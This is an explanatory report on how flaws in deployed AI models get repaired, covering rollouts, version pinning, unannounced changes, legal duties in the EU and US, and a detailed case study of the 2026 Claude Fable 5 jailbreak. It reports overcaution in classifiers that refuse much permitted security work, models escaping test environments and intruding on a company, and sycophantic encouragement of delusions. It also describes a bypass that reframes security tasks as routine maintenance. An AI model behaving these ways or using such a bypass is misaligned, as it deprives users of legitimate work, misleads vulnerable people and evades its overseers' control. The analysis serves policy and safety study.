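Some side effects are too rare for any test suite to catch. Suppose a new filter doubles the share of harmless requests that a chatbot refuses, from 0.05% to 0.1%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 47,000 requests to each version. A service with a million requests a day can collect that many in a day by giving the new version to 5% of its users.

A small release also limits the damage from a bad fix. Suppose a model gives one million answers a day, the fix ruins one in 1,000, and the operator takes two days to notice. A full release ruins 2,000 answers, while a 5% release ruins 100. McGregor and Hostetler make a similar argument about new products. In their hypothetical example, a company plans to sell a device in 30 countries but has data from only one, so it sells the device there and runs pilots in the other 29.

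The drawback is that everybody else keeps the old flaw in the meantime. Let H be the harm the flaw does each day, B the harm a bad fix would do each day if everyone had it, and q the chance that the fix is bad. Releasing to a few users first is better when

q × B > H

If a flaw causes 100 harmful answers a day (H), and there is a 2% chance (q) that the fix would cause 10,000 (B), the expected harm from the fix is q × B, or 200 harmful answers. That is more than H, so the operator should release the fix to a small group of users first. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected harm is 50, and everyone should get the fix at once. An attack that is already spreading makes H large, so operators can reasonably skip the small release if the fix is a simple filter change that they know how to undo.

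Releasing an update to a small group of users first catches only the problems the operator measures. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A small release is also nearly useless for checking a bias fix at a company that sees 400 applicants a week from each group, because a 5% release would cover only 20 people per group each week. The company can instead run both models on every applicant, act only on the old model's decisions, and compare the results.

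### Why customers stay on old versions

A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user at once. Many business customers do not want this because their software depends on how the model behaves. They instead request a specific, unchanging version by name, which is called pinning.

Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Answers about passwords and databases stayed fairly stable across the models, but answers that required strictly formatted output changed a lot. One model wrapped its answer in extra data, one wrote in the wrong programming language, and others reported errors differently. A person would hardly notice some of these changes, but a program that reads the output could stop working.

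Pinning a system to an old model delays repairs. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues studied deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. The surrounding code often relied on a model's output following a particular pattern. Systems that used stored results from an old model had to keep it running beside the new one until enough new results had built up. Security weaknesses in the models therefore often persisted for long periods. The paper recommends leaving the model unchanged and protecting it with separate defences, which engineers can update much faster.

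A host can follow that advice by putting one new filter in front of every version, including pinned ones. This works for many jailbreaks, but a bias in the weights will usually stay until the customer moves to a newer version. The customer has little reason to hurry if the bias harms job applicants rather than the customer itself.

The host can also force customers to move by retiring the old version. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, point out that providers do this routinely, so customers have to keep adapting. Retiring the old version sooner shortens users' exposure to a known flaw but risks breaking more products, so it would make sense to set the date by the flaw's urgency. Customers with a regression suite can move sooner because they can find out in hours what the new version breaks.

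### Changes that nobody announced

Some customers find out about an update only when their product starts behaving differently. The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

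The score may have fallen without any loss of ability. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50%. It had stopped working through the problem step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. The cause makes little difference to a customer, because a product that relied on the old behaviour would have failed either way. But OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the study is evidence that updates change behaviour a great deal, not that a pinned version changes.

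Chauvin and colleagues tested whether fixed versions stay fixed. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to a model and asked for a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They averaged these for each token over 24 hours and compared the averages with those of the next 24 hours:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. A large and unusual S suggests something has changed. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per model. An earlier project that ran a full set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

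One study monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 models. The rate was about one change per model every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The companies that host these models can alter the weights or the software that runs them, though customers might expect these models to be the most stable because their weights are public. The study's method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and no provider confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where the provider reveals log probabilities, which were available for fewer than a quarter of the models on one large marketplace.

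Unannounced changes are a serious problem for outside testers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Using 14 conversation openings, they compared their ChatGPT-5 results from October 2025 with another project's from August. In August, the model encouraged the user about ten times as much as it pushed back or suggested help. In October, under the same model name, the proportions were roughly reversed. Differences in method probably do not explain the reversal, since the results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same.

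The August test used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which refers only to the newest version, so OpenAI broke no commitment. But nobody can now repeat the test. If an outsider reports a flaw that the company cannot reproduce, the company may have fixed it quietly or the outsider may have made a mistake, and a third party cannot tell which. Dated versions, a public list of changes and continued access to old versions for researchers would solve most of this problem.

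Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website. A developer that checks a fix only through that interface may therefore not be checking what most users get.

Apparent changes in a model's behavior can also be due to chance. Chishti and colleagues describe a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that an unannounced change was the cause. That is possible, and they cite an Anthropic report of routing errors that affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in 2025. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

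### Copies that the developer cannot reach

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. People also train downloaded models further and share the results. Repairing the original does not fix these modified versions. Someone has to apply the repair to each one, and it may not work.

The maker of a phone, car or camera may have full control over the model inside it, but the device has to be switched on, connected and able to store the update. Some makers stop supporting old products or go out of business, and changes to some medical devices need a regulator's approval. A small patch, such as the learned prefix that Arif and colleagues built, is easier to send than a whole new model.

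On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees warned about Chinese open-weight models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), followed a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to remove than equipment, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

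Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as saying that replacing the models would take several years and billions of dollars if they became established. The estimate of years comes from an analogy with Chinese telecoms equipment. In their foreword, the chairmen describe how long it took to remove that equipment, under a $5 billion programme funded by Congress, and expect AI to follow the same pattern. But they write that replacing the models themselves and their descendants "can take months of work".

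Both estimates could be right. One company that knows where it uses a model might replace it in months, while a whole economy could take years because nobody has a list of where the models are. Neither estimate is based on a measured case. The chairmen are mainly worried about Chinese influence, but copies of a model are equally hard to trace whatever country it comes from, and that difficulty would delay an urgent repair as much as a removal.

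Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that users can test and repair these models themselves. A hospital with its own copy can run as many bias tests as it likes, keep the same version for years, change the weights without waiting for the developer, and share its repairs with other hospitals. It can also keep repairing the model if the developer loses interest, which users of a hosted model can't do.

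The strength of this reply depends on whether users want the flaw fixed. Victims of prompt injection have strong reason to install a repair. Users may also be willing to fix bias, though it usually harms other people. Someone who wants to jailbreak the model will not install the patch, and the House report puts the cost of stripping a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Self-repair also takes skills and equipment that many users lack. Open weights therefore help a competent organisation that wants its own system to be safe and fair, but they do not help against deliberate misuse.

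### How long fixes take and how often flaws return

A fix reaches different users at different times. In a hypothetical example, a developer repairs a flaw, and the 70% of users on its hosted service get the fix six days after the flaw is reported. Another 25% have pinned an older version and switch after 60 days, and the last 5% use the model in a device that updates after 200 days. The developer could truthfully announce that most users had the fix within a week. The average wait was 0.7 × 6 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 200 ≈ 29 days, and the slowest 30% of users accounted for about 86% of the total time spent exposed to the flaw.

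There is little evidence on how long AI models actually take to repair. Most of it comes from single incidents, with repair times ranging from a day or so for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o to about four months for EchoLeak and six months for Gemini's images of people. These incidents became known because they were unusual or embarrassing, so they are a poor guide to typical repair times. Bias repairs are even less well documented. The GDELT Project saw corrected biases return but did not say how many.

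Patching times are better documented for ordinary software. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. AI tools now find such weaknesses much faster, but according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of that work, the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably, and most of the weaknesses reported in bulk remain unfixed. Repairing a model's weights probably takes longer than repairing code because it involves training and much more testing.

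The closest evidence on flaws that return concerns the software around AI models. *X.js* counted how often a new advisory reported a class of vulnerability that developers had already patched in the same package. These repeats made up at most 10% of advisories in each year through 2024, but 45% (125 of 278) in the first seven months of 2026. One AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 50 of the 125, and without it the share is 34%. The median gap since the previous advisory was 11 days in AI agents and tools and 2.8 years in other libraries.

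The researchers counted only cases where the earlier patch had blocked the earlier attack, so these figures do not show that the original patches failed. The new weakness was often in different code, and popular new tools attract more people looking for weaknesses. But 11 days is short enough to suggest that developers were patching the reported case without searching for others like it. Testing unseen variants should catch this mistake.

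Larger fixes also need more follow-up repairs. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) found that in Linux, the number of follow-up repairs grows with the size of the original fix raised to the power 0.7, so a fix ten times as large needs about five times as many. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for AI models, where a small round of fine-tuning can change billions of weights.

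## Legal duties to test, repair and report

Few laws set a deadline for repairing a flawed AI model. Most existing deadlines are for reporting harm to an authority after it has happened. For example, a company may have to report an incident within fifteen days without having any deadline to fix its cause.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that screen job applicants and AI that keeps regulated products safe. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

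The main high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late.

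The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring and incident reports. But those articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining which systems are high-risk were postponed. In practice, the articles will apply to few systems before December 2027.

Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even then. A system already on the market is covered only if its design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one unit is sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without having to meet the rules.

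Once the duties apply, providers must monitor their systems' performance for as long as the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically", including data from deployers, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It sets no test interval, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that providers must write down which tests they will run and how often, so a weekly bias test and a yearly one might both comply. The Commission must publish an optional template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules start.

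Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, since Anthropic did not find a January 2026 intrusion by one of its models until August.

Article 20 comes closest to setting a repair deadline. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Offering several remedies is sensible because a provider that needs months to retrain a model can still switch it off the same day.

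### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these limits for high-risk systems:

| What happened | Latest report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

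The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Discrimination can count as a serious incident because EU anti-discrimination law protects a fundamental right. It is much harder to say when a company becomes aware of discrimination than when it becomes aware of a death. After one doubtful test result, a company might reasonably wait for more data. But a company that tested rarely, or never followed up a warning, could put off becoming aware for a long time. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, and a minimum monitoring frequency would make it more effective.

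The main limitation for security flaws is that providers must report them only after they cause harm. If a researcher finds a way to steal applicants' records and nobody has used it, the provider has no serious incident to report. These reports will therefore give authorities little information about near misses like EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant that had no known victims.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for comment on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, if a deployer, such as an employer or bank, cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A deployer would be wise to get an emergency contact from its supplier in advance.

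### Bias and security duties

Providers of high-risk systems must look for, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also make each system resilient against attackers who try to change its behaviour. The Act lists measures to prevent, detect and resolve attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.

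The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical thresholds for any of these duties and specifies neither a fairness measure nor a maximum attack success rate. This allows for differences between a hospital and a bank, but a provider cannot be sure it has done enough until the standards are published.

A new Article 4a of the EU AI Act already lets providers and deployers of any AI system use data on race, religion or disability to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and record why they needed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the amendment does not oblige anyone to test.

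These conditions fit a single investigation better than repeated testing. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But a bias can return after an update, and the company may then have to collect the data again to check for it. The ban on passing the data to other parties could also hinder outside auditors, who would have to work without it or find an arrangement that the rule allows.

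A narrower duty to repair safeguards has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU now bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image model if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the amendment's explanatory text, providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including ways around the safeguards, so in effect they have to respond when they learn of a jailbreak that produces such material.

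The text calls only for measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and it mentions open-source release as a factor. This is fair to developers who cannot recall downloaded copies, but it also makes the duty weakest for systems whose users are hardest to reach with a repair.

### The largest general models

Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the largest and most capable ones, have separate duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming), according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under Article 55, as reproduced at activeMind.legal, they must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The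 European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do. The code always requires developers to consider the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not everyday bias in a chatbot's answers.

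The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The July amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general model. The office can inspect premises and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which would be far too slow for a jailbreak already spreading.

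The first big test of these duties may come from the incidents in which models left their test environments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

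Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the companies could argue that they had planned closed tests and that the models left them by accident.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world. The companies running the tests can answer that they never intended to test there. A second reply, which seems stronger, is that Article 55 tells developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.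 It would also matter whether any of the models were already on sale when the companies tested them.

### State and federal rules in the United States

Two states impose the main American reporting duties for the largest models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

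New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. California usually allows 15 days, so a developer that operates in both states would have to plan for the shorter limit.

Both laws address catastrophes. California sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A biased hiring model would not qualify, however many people it rejected, and neither would most jailbreaks.

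Colorado tried to address bias more directly. Its 2024 law required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess the system's impact every year and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The second requirement would have been close to a legal duty to retest after a patch. Companies also had to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. But the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 while politicians argued over a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what Colorado companies must do now.

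The federal government also influences bias testing as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office followed with contract rules in December. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. A supplier that doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

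The order criticizes models that change the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did after being overcorrected for a different bias. A repair that one customer considers fair could therefore breach another customer's contract. The rules set no numerical test, so suppliers must guess how an agency would judge a borderline case.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, a central point for sharing information about security flaws. The clearinghouse could spare researchers having to find the right contact at every company. It would help less with jailbreaks that developers do not accept as vulnerabilities.

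### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City has required repeated bias testing since July 2023, before any of the laws above applied. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

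Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that their tools did not influence decisions enough to be covered, a judgement the law leaves largely to employers. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

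In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Poor call handling may partly explain this, since the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

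Relying on complaints to enforce such a law was always likely to work badly, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else. To enforce it, an authority has to look for violations itself and have staff who can recognise them.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the audit system and found that the law left key terms unclear, including what makes an auditor independent. Auditors disagreed about what an audit should involve and often had trouble getting data. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several of a supplier's customers, which could hide a problem at one of them.

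This law requires an employer to publish the ratio but not to repair a bad result, and it leaves any remedy to other laws against discrimination. Employers may be reluctant to publish, because a low ratio on their own websites is useful evidence for someone who wants to sue. A yearly audit can also go out of date the next day if the supplier changes the model.

New York's experience is good evidence that a yearly test requirement achieves little when employers can decide whether it applies to them and the authority seldom checks. It is weaker evidence about compulsory testing in general. If a law required every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, the authority could at least count the missing audits.

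### When the law slows a patch

A repair can create new legal duties if it counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or that alters its intended purpose. The European Commission says in its FAQ that such a change may require a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system meets the rules.

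A provider that retrains a hiring model to remove a bias may have to assess it again, because the new version may have different accuracy and weaknesses. For most uses outside regulated products, the provider does this assessment itself, and the delay is the time needed to test and document the new version. Careful engineers would do much of this work anyway. A change to a medical device often needs approval from an outside body, which can take much longer.

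This is harder for a firm that builds on another company's model, as in the hiring example from Punzi and colleagues. If the supplier updates the model, the firm has to work out whether its own system has changed substantially, perhaps without knowing what the supplier changed.

The exemption for older systems creates a worse incentive. A new filter or a small correction probably would not count as a significant change of design, but replacing a biased model with a redesigned one might. The provider would then have to meet every requirement at once, so it could decide that a small, weak repair is cheaper than a thorough one.

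Incident rules can also delay a repair, though usually by less. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, but it does not need their permission. A provider can reduce the conflict between repairing the system and preserving evidence by saving a copy of the faulty version, with its instructions, filters and logs, before changing anything. This is easy for a hosted model but harder for one installed on thousands of devices.

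The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more complete answer. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how it will reach users.
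3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose model predicts sepsis could plan to retrain it every quarter on recent patients. It might promise to release a new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one, both among women and among men. If the model starts missing cases among women, the company can release a retrained version as soon as it passes that test. A change outside the plan, such as predicting a different disease, may need a new application.

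The plan works best for drift and other problems that the manufacturer can foresee. It is less useful against an unfamiliar kind of bias, because nobody will have written a protocol for it. The FDA usually does not need to review changes made only to strengthen a device's cybersecurity, so a hospital may get a security fix sooner than a bias fix, even if the bias is doing more harm.

The AI Act leaves room for something similar. Its definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment, and the instructions for use must list them. A provider could describe regular filter updates or retraining in advance, with limits on how much performance may change. This would be worth doing before the first incident, when there is time to think about which repairs are likely.

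Regulators can also loosen their checks as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor and reversible.

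Even if the physician finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 independent cases and about 0.6% after 500. That may be acceptable for a low-risk use such as acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill. A mistake that affects only patients with darker skin could also go unnoticed if there are few such patients among the first 500, so reviewers should count the cases in each group as well as the total.

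The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that treated those patients. If the company changes the model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample could take months to reveal a new fault. It would be safer to return to the earlier stage of review after a large change and let small repairs go ahead under the weekly checks.

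## From report to repair: Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

In June 2026, no American law set a deadline for repairing a jailbroken model. But about a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed rules that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. Both sides gave their accounts publicly, so the dates from report to repair are unusually well documented.

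Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the public. Its classifiers flagged requests that might help with a cyberattack and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around these safeguards. Fable 5 refused to search some code for security weaknesses, but it did much the same work when they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

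| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about the bypass |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
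| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 7 August | Anthropic loosens the separate safeguards on biology |

The controls barred Anthropic from offering either model to foreign nationals without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that they included the National Security Agency. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

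### What the government asked for

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

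There are conflicting accounts of what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to repair the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company replies that it never refused to fix anything and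 that officials only asked it to withdraw the model in the first call.

Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the model within 90 minutes, because Fable 5 stayed online until about 10 p.m. It is much less clear whether the company refused to repair it. Nobody could have retrained and properly tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model by then was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and Sacks based his account on conversations with other people.

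Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. By then the company had seen a report that it believed to be the basis for the order, but the government had given it only verbal evidence.

### The dispute over severity

Officials thought that a known weakness in so capable a model had to be fixed immediately. Sacks argued that it was hard to describe a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon as anything but serious. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. The officials' position is reasonable because when one change of wording gets past a safeguard, nobody knows what else it will unlock until somebody tests it, and attackers can use it in the meantime.

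Officials may also have believed that attackers were already doing so. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

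Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company found that weaker public models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Of these models, Kimi matters most for judging severity, because the US government could not have withdrawn it.

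Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as defensive work that every capable model should be able to do. Defenders need a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

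Her judgement deserves weight, although Anthropic chose her and she had campaigned against export controls on security tools before. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, counts about 100 signatories to an open letter against the controls, including security professionals from Nvidia and Google, but the letter adds less than that number suggests. Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so although they were well placed to say what other models could do and how much defenders needed Fable 5, they could not say exactly what the researchers had found.

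Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also has a gap. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with weaknesses that were already public or deliberately planted. Weaker models could be expected to find these too. A better test would apply the technique to weaknesses that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account gives no results from a test like this.

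On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the demonstrated harm was small, and the worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate. The severity scale Anthropic later drafted would probably rate the finding as only informational. But officials were entitled to ask what else the technique could do, and restricting access for a few days to find out would have been easier to defend than either side's position.

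In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have complied with the first request and taken the model down, because a government that claims an emergency deserves some deference before it has proved its case. Others doubted the government's motives, since it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind the decision. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

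### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement came from a feature that Anthropic calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day about software security, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier gives each a danger score from 0 to 1. With invented figures, moving the cut-off might have this effect:

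| Requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.5 or more | 10 | 100 |
| Score of 0.2 or more | 1 | 1,500 |

The lower cut-off stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks 1,400 more harmless ones. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If rewording reduces a harmful request's score from 0.7 to 0.4, the request gets past the higher cut-off but not the lower one.

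Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the model, it handed roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had worked only on requests within this margin, which were unlikely to do harm. An outsider could not have known that. When a model refuses a task and then does it after the request is reworded, a safeguard appears to have failed, and the refusal suggests that the developer considers the task dangerous.

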